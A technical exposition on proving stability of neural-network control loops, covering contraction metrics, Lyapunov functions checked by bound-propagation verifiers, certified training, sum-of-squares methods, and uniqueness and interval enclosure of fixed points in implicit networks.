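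To see why, let d = x − y be the difference between two trajectories. Its squared length changes at the rate 2d·(f(x) − f(y)), and f(x) − f(y) equals Md, where M is the average of the Jacobian along the straight segment from y to x. The set is convex, so it contains this segment. Therefore d·Md is at most −c|d|², and |d| shrinks exponentially at rate c or faster.

Other ways of measuring distance have their own matrix measures. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, the measure is the largest value of aᵢᵢ + Σ|aᵢⱼ| over the rows i, where the sum runs over j ≠ i. For the spiral, this is −1 + a, which is positive when no box is invariant. The spiral is contracting even then, because the measure for ordinary distance is −1 for every a.

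### Why contraction gives a single equilibrium

Suppose a loop is contracting on a closed, convex, forward-invariant set K. Let φ map each state to the state one unit of time later.

1. Invariance means that φ sends K into itself, and contraction means that it multiplies distances by at most e^(−c), which is less than 1. Since K is closed, Banach's theorem gives exactly one fixed point p of φ in K.
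2. The state p might still lie on a periodic orbit that repeats after one unit of time. But then every state on that orbit would also be a fixed point of φ in K, and there is only one. So p is an equilibrium.
3. The distance from any trajectory in K to p is at most e^(−ct) times its starting value, so it goes to zero. Therefore p attracts all of K, which contains no other equilibrium and no periodic orbit.

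A Newton-type test also proves existence and uniqueness, but contraction adds convergence.

The conclusion can fail if the region is not invariant. The loop x' = 5 − x is contracting everywhere, but its equilibrium, 5, is outside [0, 1]. The conclusion can also fail if the region is not convex. The loop x' = −x + 2 tanh(x) has a negative slope on the intervals [−3, −1] and [1, 3], whose union is closed and invariant but contains two equilibria.

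The proof does not require knowing the equilibrium in advance. The speed |f(x)| along a trajectory also decays at rate c, so the trajectory from x₀ has length at most |f(x₀)|/c, and the equilibrium p lies within that distance of x₀. For the one-neuron loop with a bias of 0.1, the interval [−0.5, 0.5] is invariant and the slope there is at most −0.57. Since f(0) = 0.1, the equilibrium lies within 0.176 of 0, and the actual distance is 0.1007.

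Contraction is useful when the plant's equations are unknown. In *Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis*, Yin, De Persis and colleagues (2025) fit a neural network to data from the plant and then design a controller that makes the model contracting. They prove that the true system converges to a neighbourhood of its unknown equilibrium, and that the size of this neighbourhood depends on the model's error. However, they assume, rather than prove, that the model has an invariant set.

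### Metrics that vary with the state

In the original one-neuron loop, the region of attraction of 0 extends to ±1.915, but the slope of f is negative only for |x| below about 0.881. Trajectories therefore contract in ordinary distance in only about 46% of the region. In the rest of the region, two nearby trajectories on the same side of 0 move apart at first, although both eventually converge to 0.

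A different way of measuring distance can remove this kind of temporary growth. In the system x₁' = −x₁ + 4x₂, x₂' = −x₂, both eigenvalues of the matrix are −1, but the matrix measure is +1, so some distances grow at first. Multiplying x₂ by 4 before measuring distance changes the measure to −0.5.

A contraction metric allows such weights to vary with the state. It assigns to each state x a symmetric matrix M(x) with positive eigenvalues, and the length of a small displacement v at x is √(vᵀM(x)v). The condition for contraction at rate c becomes

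M Df + (Df)ᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM ≤ 0,

which means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. Here Ṁ is the rate at which M changes as the state moves along f.

With one state variable, write M = m², so that a displacement v has length m(x)|v|. The condition becomes (mf)' ≤ −cm. For the one-neuron loop, choose

m(x) = x/(2 tanh(x) − x), with m(0) = 1.

Then mf = −x, whose slope is −1 everywhere, so the condition holds with c equal to 1 divided by the largest value of m. On [−1.8, 1.8], m rises to 19 and the rate is 0.052. On [−1.9, 1.9], which is 99% of the region of attraction, m rises to 152 and the rate is 0.0066. No metric could give contraction on the whole region with its endpoints included, because the closed interval from 0 to 1.915 is invariant and contains two equilibria.

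With a state-dependent metric, the distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them, which is usually curved. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, state the conditions under which Banach's theorem still gives a unique equilibrium. The invariant set must contain the shortest path between any two of its points and be complete, meaning it has no missing limit points.

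The eigenvalues of M must also stay between two positive numbers, a and b. Otherwise, the measured distance could shrink merely because M does. Even with these limits, the ordinary distance between two trajectories can grow by a factor of up to √(b/a) before it decays.

### Certifying contraction for trained controllers

A suitable metric is hard to find by hand, so researchers train a second network to supply M(x). In *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric* (2021), Sun, Jha and Fan trained such a network together with the controller, penalizing violations of the condition at sampled states. To prove contraction on a whole region, a verifier must also bound the condition's matrix at the states between samples. It can compute these bounds from enclosures of the networks and their Jacobians, but it must then show that no matrix within the bounds has a positive eigenvalue.

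Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, replaces all the possible matrices on a box with one matrix G. Each diagonal entry of G is the upper bound on the corresponding entry of those matrices, and each off-diagonal entry is the largest absolute value the corresponding entry can take. G is therefore a Metzler matrix, meaning that its off-diagonal entries are non-negative. For any vector v and any matrix A within the bounds, vᵀAv ≤ |v|ᵀG|v|, where |v| is the vector of absolute values of v's entries. If G has no positive eigenvalue, neither does A, so one eigenvalue computation can show this for every matrix on the box.

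Davydov applied the test to a pendulum balanced upright. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the metric network had two of 32. Training began on a small region split into 256 boxes and enlarged the region whenever all the boxes passed the test. After 20,000 training passes, the certified region covered angles up to 160 degrees from upright and angular velocities up to 5.33. But the paper sets c = 0 in its analysis and does not report the rate used in the experiment. With c = 0, distances between trajectories cannot grow but need not shrink, so the loop x' = 0 would pass even though every state is an equilibrium.

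Taking absolute values can also make the test fail when the condition holds. For example, the 3 × 3 matrix whose entries are all −1 has eigenvalues −3, 0 and 0. Its Metzler version has 1 in place of −1 off the diagonal, which raises the largest eigenvalue from 0 to 1. Splitting the box does not help here, because the entries are known exactly.

The 2026 paper by Harapanahalli and colleagues avoids this loss by computing exactly the largest matrix measure of any matrix within the bounds. With n state variables, the bounds describe a box of matrices with 2^(n²) corners. The entry in row i and column j contributes vᵢAᵢⱼvⱼ to vᵀAv, so only the signs of v's entries determine which corner is worst, and checking 2^n corners is enough. For n = 10, this reduces the number of corners to check from more than 10³⁰ to 1,024.

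They also reduce the dependency problem by bounding a matrix G for which G + Gᵀ equals the left-hand side of the condition. The formula for G repeats fewer terms. In their one-variable example, bounding the left-hand side directly gives [−5.75, 1.5], which is too loose to prove the condition, while bounding 2G gives [−5, 0], which proves it.

With these two changes, they trained a controller and metric for a quadrotor with ten state variables. The certified region covers positions up to 10 from the centre, velocities up to 5, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. They split this region into 729 boxes. Training took 736 seconds, including 164 for compilation. Earlier guarantees based on sampling were impractical in ten dimensions.

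However, the guaranteed convergence is slow. Training required only c = 0.001, a = 0.01 and b = 100. With these values, the ordinary distance between two trajectories could grow a hundredfold, and the bound on it stays above the starting distance for about 4,600 time units (77 minutes if the unit is a second). The simulated quadrotor behaved much better than the bound guarantees.

The regions for the pendulum and the quadrotor are both boxes that include positions and velocities, so neither can be forward-invariant. Some of the simulated quadrotor trajectories left the region and later returned. The proof of a unique equilibrium therefore does not apply to either full box. If an equilibrium lies inside the box, one can instead use a ball around it, defined by the metric and small enough to fit within the box. Contraction makes this ball invariant, but it may be much smaller than the box,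 and finding it requires computing shortest paths.

The quadrotor's controller can also follow a moving target. For a reference trajectory x*(t) produced by the input u*(t), it applies

u = π(x) − π(x*) + u*.

When x = x*, the first two terms cancel, so the quadrotor stays on the reference. Convergence to the reference requires a tube around it, measured in the metric M, to lie inside the certified region. Convergence also restricts how M may vary, so the metric network takes only positions and velocities as inputs.

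In discrete time, the loop's map g must shrink distances, and Banach's theorem then applies directly to g. Under Euler's method with step size h, the one-neuron loop's map has slope g'(x) = 1 + h f'(x). Where |x| < 0.881, this slope is between −1 and 1 as long as h is less than 2. At h = 3, the slope at 0 is −2, so g is not a contraction near 0.

Many contraction conditions use derivatives, which do not exist at the kinks of a ReLU network. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives a condition that requires g only to be continuous. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN can check this condition, so the method also works for ReLU controllers.

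## Stability and the region of attraction

Contraction compares every pair of trajectories, but proving convergence to one equilibrium only requires comparing each trajectory with that equilibrium. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium x*, positive at every other state in a region, and decreasing along trajectories. For the one-neuron loop x' = x − 2 tanh(x), V(x) = x² meets these conditions throughout the region of attraction, which ends at ±1.915, whereas contraction there needed a metric that varies with the state.

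### The decrease conditions

In discrete time, the condition is

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1, so V shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. In continuous time, V changes along a trajectory at the rate V' = ∇V(x)·f(x), where ∇V is the gradient of V, and the condition is

V' ≤ −κV(x)

for some κ > 0. The value of V then decays at least as fast as e^(−κt).

For the one-neuron loop, V' = 2x f(x) = 2x² − 4x tanh(x). The condition holds on [−1.8, 1.8] with κ = 0.10, but on [−1.9, 1.9] only with κ = 0.013. A larger region lowers the guaranteed rate because the state with the slowest decay rate determines κ.

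V' is zero at every equilibrium, so if the condition holds throughout a region, the region contains no equilibrium other than x*.

V must also keep decreasing along the whole trajectory. The loop g(x) = 2x is unstable, but it passed a decrease test near 0 because V had a peak there and trajectories soon left the tested interval. The usual safeguard is to require V to be positive away from x* and to certify a sublevel set, the set of states where V is below some level ρ. A trajectory can leave this set only if V increases.

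### Checking the conditions on a box

A verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN takes a box as its input, but a sublevel set of V usually has a curved boundary. Earlier methods proved that V decreases along trajectories throughout a box B and then looked for the largest sublevel set inside B. For the one-neuron loop with B = [−2, 2], the proof fails because V increases along trajectories at states between 1.915 and 2.

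Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, have the verifier prove a weaker statement. At every state x in B, at least one of these must hold:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) lies in B

The certified region S consists of the states in B where V < ρ. From any state x in S, the next state g(x) lies in B and has a lower V, so it is also in S. Requiring g(x) to lie in B takes two inequalities per coordinate. Without this requirement, a trajectory could leave B and reach a state where the decrease in V is unverified.

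The sublevel set may extend beyond the box, so S can be larger than the earlier methods allowed. Yang and colleagues give the example of a loop that multiplies a two-dimensional state by 0.9 at every step, with V = x₁² + x₂² and B the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The largest sublevel set inside B is the unit disc, which covers 79% of the square, while the new condition certifies the whole square.

In continuous time, a trajectory can leave the box only by crossing a face. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues therefore requires that f not point outwards on any part of a face where V is at or below the certified level. This is the test for invariant boxes, restricted to part of each face. Mechanical plants need the restriction because no box of positions and velocities is invariant for them. The verifier also has to bound ∇V, using the same extended computation graph that encloses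 Jacobians.

### The gap at the equilibrium

At x*, both V and V' are zero, so even a tiny overestimate of V' makes its upper bound positive. For the one-neuron loop on [0, w], plain interval arithmetic encloses 2x² − 4x tanh(x) in

[−4w tanh(w), 2w²].

Because of the dependency problem, the upper end of the interval bound on V' is positive however small w is, although V' itself is never positive in the box. Linear bounds with the McCormick envelope reduce the upper end only to about w². Halving the box does not help, because one of the halves still touches 0.

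Plain interval arithmetic easily verifies that V' < 0 on a box [a, b] that does not touch 0 if b² < 2a tanh(a), which allows b to be about 1.4 times a. Fourteen boxes cover the range from 0.01 to 1, and about 13 more extend it down to 0.0001. Adding boxes can bring the verified range as close to the equilibrium as the user likes, but this method can't reach the equilibrium itself.

One workaround is to exclude a small level set around x*. For continuous time, Li and colleagues' tutorial describes checking the decrease only where V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. Together with the condition on the faces, this proves that every trajectory starting where V ≤ c₂ reaches the set where V ≤ c₁ in finite time and then stays there. In the one-neuron loop, suppose κ = 0.01, c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 3.61, so the decrease must hold for |x| between 0.1 and 1.9. The proof guarantees that |x| falls to 0.1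 within ln(361)/0.01 ≈ 589 units of time, though from 1.9 it actually takes about 8.

The other workaround is a tolerance. A discrete-time example in the tutorial asks the verifier to prove

V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 10⁻⁶.

V then falls by a tenth at each step, except for an error of up to 10⁻⁶, so it ends up no higher than about 10⁻⁵. With V = x², |x| ends up at most about 0.0032. The term 0.1V(x) is essential because if the inequality only required V(g(x)) − V(x) < 10⁻⁶, V could keep increasing for ever.

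Both workarounds prove that the state gets close to the equilibrium, but not that it converges to it. For example, suppose the plant x' = −x + u has the controller u = 0.02 tanh(100x). V = x² decreases wherever |x| > 0.0192, so a verifier that excludes |x| ≤ 0.02 accepts the loop. But 0 is an unstable equilibrium, and the state settles at about 0.0192 or −0.0192. Li and colleagues argue that the excluded set is so small in practice that their theorem essentially proves a region of attraction. Ending up within 0.02 of the target is good enough for many uses, but it would be false to claim that the target in this example is stable.

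The code for the exclusion can also contain errors. Wu and colleagues (2023) verified a controller for PVTOL, a model of an aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, on a box of half-width 1 in six state variables. They meant to exclude only the states whose coordinates are all smaller than 0.1 in absolute value. Yang and colleagues found that the code instead excluded every state with at least one coordinate that small, so it checked only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the box instead of all but a millionth. With the error corrected, training no longer succeeded.

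### Closing the gap

For the one-neuron loop, factoring out x² removes the difficulty:

V' = x² (2 − 4 tanh(x)/x).

On (0, 0.5], tanh(x)/x is at least 0.924, so the bracket is at most −1.69 and V' is negative. By symmetry, V' is also negative on [−0.5, 0). Ordinary boxes cover the rest of the range up to 1.9, and together the two parts prove that every state in [−1.9, 1.9] converges to 0.

With several variables, the Jacobian provides the factorization. Take V = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*), where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. On a box that contains x*, f(x) = M(x − x*), where M is the average of the Jacobian along the segment from x* to x. Therefore

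V' = (x − x*)ᵀ(PM + MᵀP)(x − x*).

If PM + MᵀP has only negative eigenvalues for every matrix M in the Jacobian enclosure, then V' is negative at every state in the box except x*. This is the contraction condition with a constant metric, and the same matrix tests can check it. Solving PA + AᵀP = −I, where A is the Jacobian at the approximate equilibrium, gives a good P. The proof covers the excluded level set if the box contains all of it.

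If the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at x* all have negative real parts (or, in discrete time, absolute values below 1), then x* is asymptotically stable. A program can rigorously enclose a simple eigenvalue by applying a Newton-type test to the eigenvector equation. However, the eigenvalue condition guarantees convergence only from some neighbourhood of unspecified size, which might be smaller than the excluded set. The matrix condition gives convergence from a known region.

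A ReLU controller with a linear plant makes the local proof simple. If no neuron switches at x*, the loop is exactly linear on a small box around x*. M is then a single matrix, and one eigenvalue computation is enough. If x* lies on a kink, the condition must hold with the same P for the matrix of every linear piece that meets there. It then also holds for all weighted averages of these matrices.

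Another remedy is to use a V with a corner at the equilibrium. With V = |x|, the one-neuron loop has V' = x − 2 tanh(x) for positive x. On [0, 0.5], the chord 0.924x is a lower bound for tanh(x), so V' ≤ −0.84x, which is negative for every positive x in the interval. The bound and V' both shrink to zero linearly in x. This argument requires a box with an edge exactly at 0. The neural Lyapunov functions of Yang and colleagues include a sum of absolute values that has such a corner, and their version of the verifier gives priority to cuts through the equilibrium.

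### Anchoring V at the true equilibrium

A bias of 0.1 in the one-neuron controller moves the equilibrium to 0.1007. If V is still x², then V' is positive between 0 and 0.1007, because the state there moves away from 0. A verifier will find this violation unless the excluded set covers that interval.

Yang and colleagues prevent the problem by building the equilibrium into the controller. If φ is the network and u* is the input that holds the plant still at the target x*, the controller is

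π(x) = φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*,

clipped to the actuator's limits. At x = x* the network terms cancel and the output is u*, whatever the weights are. Training can therefore change the weights freely without moving the equilibrium away from the target. The plant model has to be right about u*, and u* has to lie within the limits.

They anchor V in the same way. One version is the quadratic function (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*), where training chooses the matrix R and ε is a small positive number. The other takes a network φ_V and uses

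V(x) = |φ_V(x) − φ_V(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where the last term is the sum of absolute values mentioned above. Both are zero at x* and positive elsewhere for any R and any weights, so the verifier only has to check the decrease and the condition that keeps trajectories in the box.

Detailleur and colleagues correct the equilibrium after training instead. They look for the smallest change to the weights and biases of the output layer that makes the controller's output zero at the origin.

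When a controller is already in use and may not be altered, a Newton-type test can locate the equilibrium within a tiny box, but its exact coordinates remain unknown. The factored condition still proves convergence to the true equilibrium, wherever it lies in the box, because the condition involves only P and the Jacobian enclosure.

### Quadratic constraints and sums of squares

Some methods replace the search over boxes with an algebraic identity. Write y for tanh(x) in the one-neuron loop, so that V' = 2x² − 4xy. For all numbers x and y,

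−V' = 8(y − x/2)(x − y) + 2(2y − x)².

For every non-zero x between −1.915 and 1.915, tanh(x) lies strictly between x/2 and x, so the product is positive. The last term is a square, so it cannot be negative. V therefore decreases throughout the region of attraction, and the proof does not need to divide the region into boxes or exclude a neighbourhood of the origin.

The inequality (y − x/2)(x − y) ≥ 0 is a quadratic constraint that confines the neuron's graph to a sector between two lines. The method of quadratic constraints uses such an inequality for every neuron and searches for a quadratic V and a set of non-negative multipliers (the 8 in the example) that leave a non-negative remainder. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which certain unknown matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. Standard solvers handle these problems well at moderate sizes.

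The drawback is that the proof must hold for every function in the sector, not just for the network. The sector between 0 and x contains tanh for all x, but it also contains y = 0, which applies no control. The plant is then x' = x, which is unstable, so no Lyapunov function can prove stability from that constraint alone. The narrower sector between x/2 and x works, but it contains tanh only for |x| ≤ 1.915, so the user has to limit the region before knowing how large a region the method can certify.

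Sum-of-squares programming is more general. It allows V and the multipliers to be polynomials of higher degree, and shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, again with a semidefinite program. It can also describe a ReLU exactly. The output y of a ReLU with input z is the only number that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

The plant's equations must also be polynomial. No finite set of polynomial equations and inequalities describes tanh exactly, so Detailleur and colleagues introduce replacement activation functions that resemble tanh and softplus but can be described exactly in this way. A controller that uses the original functions still needs an approximate description.

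The decrease condition in Detailleur and colleagues' method requires V to fall by at least |x|² at each step. Both V and this margin shrink to zero at the equilibrium, so the condition covers the equilibrium too.

Their 2025 papers include two examples, each with two state variables. One is a mass on a spring with a bounded input and bounded damping. They proved convergence to the origin from every state, using a V of degree four. The plant would settle without any control because damping removes its energy, so the proof mainly shows that the controller does not prevent this. For the other plant, only a local proof is possible, because no admissible input can bring the second state variable back below 2 once it reaches 2. Its controller has two hidden layers of five ReLUs and two more ReLUs that clip the output. It imitates a model predictive controller, which computes a new optimal plan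 at every step.

For the local proof, the algorithm starts with a small region around the origin and a quadratic V from the linearized loop. It solves a sequence of semidefinite programs, each of which enlarges the region or leaves it unchanged. It stopped after seven rounds, when it reached the solver's numerical tolerance. The final region is smaller than the set of states from which the original controller can find a plan, but it includes some states outside that set.

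The solver uses floating-point arithmetic with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so the proof has a small gap at the equilibrium. The coefficients printed for the spring example give V a linear term of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷x₁, which should be zero. As a result, V is slightly negative at some states within about 10⁻¹⁰ of the origin. This makes no practical difference, but a strict proof would require setting the stray coefficients to zero and rechecking the result in exact arithmetic.

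### Training a controller with its proof

Semidefinite programming finds a V for a given controller. Bound propagation can only check a V that someone supplies, so researchers usually train the controller and V together. Yang and colleagues use counterexample-guided training:

1. Starting from many states in the box, gradient ascent looks for states that violate the verification condition.
2. The program adds these counterexamples to the training set.
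3. Gradient descent adjusts the controller and V to reduce the violations on the whole training set.
4. After enough rounds, the verifier checks the condition on the entire box.

Earlier versions of this loop called a slow exact solver in step 1. Yang and colleagues found that gradient ascent was enough, since only step 4 needs to be rigorous. They use bisection to find the largest ρ for which verification succeeds.

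The training objective must also reward a large region. Otherwise, training can satisfy the condition trivially by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere. Yang and colleagues select states they want inside the region and penalize values of V above ρ at those states. They also penalize large weights, which makes verification easier.

The choice of condition was decisive for the 2D quadrotor, a drone model that moves in a vertical plane. When V had to decrease on the whole box, gradient ascent could always find new counterexamples during training, and no controller passed verification. Training and verification both succeeded once V had to decrease only where V < ρ.

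A network without known counterexamples can still be slow to verify, because the bounds on it may be loose. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* therefore trains on boxes as well as single states. The verifier's bound on the worst violation in a box is a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it. When the bound on a box stays positive, the program splits the box and continues training on both halves. For the quadrotor, training began with 46,336 boxes and ended 1.5 hours later with 29 million. About 96% of these needed no further splitting, and the final verification can start from them instead of the whole region.

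The table compares the two training methods. The verification times for certified training include this head start. The region sizes are the paper's estimates of volume in the state space, made by counting grid points.

| System | State variables | Counterexample-guided: time, region | Certified: time, region | Certified region as share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, low torque | 2 | 25 s, 187 | 2.2 s, 458 | 79% |
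| Path tracking, low torque | 2 | 34 s, 10.5 | 3.6 s, 14.0 | 39% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s, 1.35 | 8% |
| PVTOL | 6 | – | 16 s, 47.0 | 0.9% |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.29 | 49 s, 54.4 | 1.0% |
| 2D quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

In the last row, the controller receives only the distances that a lidar sensor measures along six rays. Another network, called an observer, estimates the state from these distances. Four of the eight variables are the errors of that estimate, and the proof shows that they go to zero along with the state. Yang and colleagues point out that sum-of-squares methods cannot handle this sensor, because its output is not a polynomial of the state.

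Sources differ on the speedup for the quadrotor. The tutorial by Li and colleagues reports that certified training produced a model that was 5 times faster to verify than a counterexample-trained one. In the paper on certified training, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 144 seconds (about 27 times faster), and to 49 seconds (about 80 times faster) when verification started from the training boxes. Starting from these boxes helped even more with the lidar, where verification without them had not finished after 12 hours.

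The gains in region size look more modest when measured per dimension. The lidar quadrotor's region grew 164-fold in volume, which in eight dimensions equals stretching it by a factor of 1.9 in each direction. For the quadrotor without lidar, a 16-fold increase corresponds to a factor of 1.6. Geometry also partly explains why the regions fill only a small share of the box, since even a ball that touches every face of a six-dimensional cube fills only 8% of it.

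Both of these training methods are for discrete time. For continuous time, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use a theorem of Zubov that describes a Lyapunov function V rising from 0 at the equilibrium to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. For the one-neuron loop, (x/1.915)² is such a function. The training program estimates the edge from where V reaches 1, and uses the estimate to choose samples and enlarge the training region. For the final proof, the researchers extended alpha-beta-CROWN to propagate bounds through the Jacobian, whereas earlier continuous-time work had relied on solvers such as dReal. They also avoided the repeated verification runs that bisection requires.

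## Networks whose output is itself a fixed point

The controllers so far compute their output in a fixed number of layers. A deep equilibrium model, also called an implicit neural network, solves an equation instead. Given an input x, it finds hidden values z that satisfy

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b)

and outputs y = Cz + c, where σ applies the activation function to each entry. An ordinary network would give the same output if it applied one layer over and over, with x fed in each time, until the values stopped changing. Layered networks are the special case in which W connects each layer only to the next.

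A closed loop with such a controller has one fixed-point problem inside another. For example, if the one-neuron controller has a connection to itself with weight −0.5, then z = tanh(x − 0.5z) and u = −2z. At an equilibrium of x' = x + u, x equals 2z, so z = tanh(1.5z). The solutions are 0 and about ±0.859, so the self-connection moves the outer equilibria from about ±1.915 to about ±1.717. With more variables, a Newton-type test can treat x and z together as the unknowns. But the loop is well defined only if the controller's equation has exactly one solution for each x.

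### When the equation has exactly one solution

The output z of a single ReLU neuron with self-weight 2 and input x must satisfy z = ReLU(2z + x). For x = 1 this equation has no solution, because 2z + 1 is larger than z for every z ≥ 0. For x = −1 it has two, 0 and 1. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, point out that general deep equilibrium models don't guarantee exactly one solution, and they restrict the weight matrix W so that there always is one.

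For activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1, such as ReLU and tanh, any one of these conditions is enough:

- Norm bound: the norm of W is below 1. The right-hand side of the equation then shrinks distances, and Banach's theorem applies.
- Monotone-operator condition: the largest eigenvalue of (W + Wᵀ)/2 is at most 1 − m for some m > 0.
- Non-Euclidean contraction condition: for some positive weights ηᵢ, every row i satisfies wᵢᵢ + Σ|wᵢⱼ|ηⱼ/ηᵢ < 1, where the sum runs over j ≠ i.

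The last two bound the matrix measure of W, which contraction proofs apply to the Jacobian. The matrix measure depends on the signs of the diagonal entries, so a strongly negative self-connection helps keep it small, even though it increases the norm.

The proof for the monotone condition also gives an algorithm. For ReLU, the damped update

z ← ReLU(z + α(Wz + Ux + b − z))

has the same fixed points as the original equation for any α > 0. Before the ReLU acts, it turns a difference d between two states into d − α(I − W)d. The squared length of this vector is at most (1 − 2αm + α²L²)|d|², where L is the norm of I − W. If α is below 2m/L², the factor is less than 1. ReLU never increases distances, so Banach's theorem gives exactly one fixed point, and the damped update converges to it. Winston and Kolter also use Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which works for every α > 0 and usually needs fewer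 steps, but requires the inverse of a matrix built from W.

Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, introduced the third condition. Their algorithm averages z with σ(Wz + Ux + b), which amounts to Euler's method for

z' = −z + σ(Wz + Ux + b).

The third condition makes this system contracting, so it has one equilibrium and every trajectory converges to it.

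Three networks with two units show how the conditions differ. The numbers in brackets are the matrix measures, which have to be below 1.

| Rows of W | Norm bound | Monotone | Non-Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, −1), (1, −4) | fails | holds (−4) | holds (−3) |
| (0, 2), (−2, 0) | fails | holds (0) | fails (at least 2) |
| (−2, 8), (0, −2) | fails | fails (2) | holds (−1, with η = (8, 1)) |

The norm bound fails for all three matrices in every norm, because each has an eigenvalue of absolute value at least 2. The first matrix comes from *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2021), where the example has Ux = (x₁ + x₂, x₂ − x₁) and no bias. At x = (0.2, 0.5), repeating the layer from z = (0, 0) alternates between (0.7, 0.3) and (0, 0) forever. The damped update with α = 0.1 roughly halves every distance at each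 step and converges to the only solution, about (0.123, 0.085).

The non-Euclidean condition is weaker than the norm bounds used in earlier work, but the second row shows that it is not weaker than the monotone condition. The result in the third row, where the monotone condition fails, depends on the weights η. If the monotone condition may also weight the units, that matrix satisfies it too, for example when the second unit has twice the weight of the first. Every W that meets the non-Euclidean condition also meets the monotone condition for some choice of weights. The non-Euclidean condition has the advantage of measuring distance by the largest coordinate, which suits inputs that vary over a box.

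Training can easily push W out of the permitted set, so designers build the condition into the formula for W. Winston and Kolter write

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

and train A and B freely. This formula produces exactly the matrices that satisfy the monotone condition with margin m. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the choice of condition made little difference to accuracy. Jafarpour and colleagues report 97.2% with a norm bound, 97.6% with the monotone condition and 97.7% with their own, for networks of 100 units.

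### Enclosing the solution for a box of inputs

Suppose each input in the two-unit example may vary by up to 0.05 in either direction, so that x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.6, 0.8] and x₂ − x₁ lies in [0.2, 0.4]. The network chooses class 1 if z₁ − z₂ is positive. To prove that it chooses class 1 for every allowed input, a verifier has to enclose all the corresponding fixed points.

Interval iteration treats the lower ends l and upper ends u of the hidden values as unknowns and applies interval arithmetic to the layer. For the first unit this gives

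l₁ = ReLU(−4u₁ − u₂ + 0.6), u₁ = ReLU(−4l₁ − l₂ + 0.8).

Adding the matching equations for the second unit gives a system with at least two solutions. One is the box [0, 0.8] × [0, 1.2], which is valid but far too large. In another, the lower ends are above the upper ends. Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks*, prove that interval iteration converges if every eigenvalue of |W|, the matrix of absolute values, is smaller than 1 in magnitude. That condition fails here because |W| has the eigenvalue 5. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, restrict the weights so that the interval equation always has exactly one solution.

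Davydov and colleagues change only the term for a unit's connection to itself:

l₁ = ReLU(−4l₁ − u₂ + 0.6), u₁ = ReLU(−4u₁ − l₂ + 0.8).

The doubled equation describes the embedding system for z' = −z + σ(Wz + Ux + b) at equilibrium. On the face where z₁ = l₁, the first unit's value is l₁, so there is no reason to use u₁ in its place. If W meets the non-Euclidean condition, the doubled equation has exactly one solution, and the box it defines contains the fixed point for every input in the input box. Solving it takes about as long as evaluating the network twice. For a layered network, it gives the same result as interval bound propagation.

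| Method | z₁ | z₂ | z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval iteration | [0, 0.8] | [0, 1.2] | [−1.2, 0.8] |
| Lipschitz bound | – | – | [−0.162, 0.238] |
| Embedding | [0.098, 0.148] | [0.060, 0.110] | [−0.012, 0.088] |
| True range | [0.104, 0.142] | [0.065, 0.104] | [0.015, 0.062] |

The Lipschitz bound in the table comes from *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2022). The embedding gives nearly the true range for each unit, but it cannot prove that z₁ − z₂ is positive because a box does not record how the two units are related.

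Müller and colleagues keep that relation in their verifier, Craft, by pushing zonotopes through the solver's iterations. This is a form of abstract interpretation, a general technique for analysing programs by running them on sets instead of single values. Craft works as follows:

1. Compute the fixed point for the centre of the input box, and start with the set that contains only this point.
2. Apply one solver step to the whole set and all the inputs at once, and enclose the result.
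3. If the new set lies inside the previous one, it contains every fixed point. Otherwise, enlarge it slightly and go back to step 2.
4. Apply more solver steps to tighten the set, and check the output after each.

Step 3 works because if the exact solver starts anywhere in the set, it stays there. The solver converges to the fixed point, so the set must contain the fixed point. In the two-unit example, Craft proves that every input in the box belongs to class 1.

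Checking whether one zonotope lies inside another is very slow with hundreds of units. Craft therefore uses zonotopes with only as many generators as units, plus a box for the remaining error, and a conservative containment test whose running time grows with the cube of the number of units. Without the enlargement in step 3, Craft found an enclosure for 50 of 100 test images instead of all 100, and certified 9 instead of 30.

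The certificate applies to the exact fixed point, but a deployed solver stops when its steps become small. If each step shrinks distances by a factor q, the remaining error is at most q/(1 − q) times the last change. With q = 0.51, as in the example, this bound is about the size of the last change. A designer can add the bound to the enclosure.

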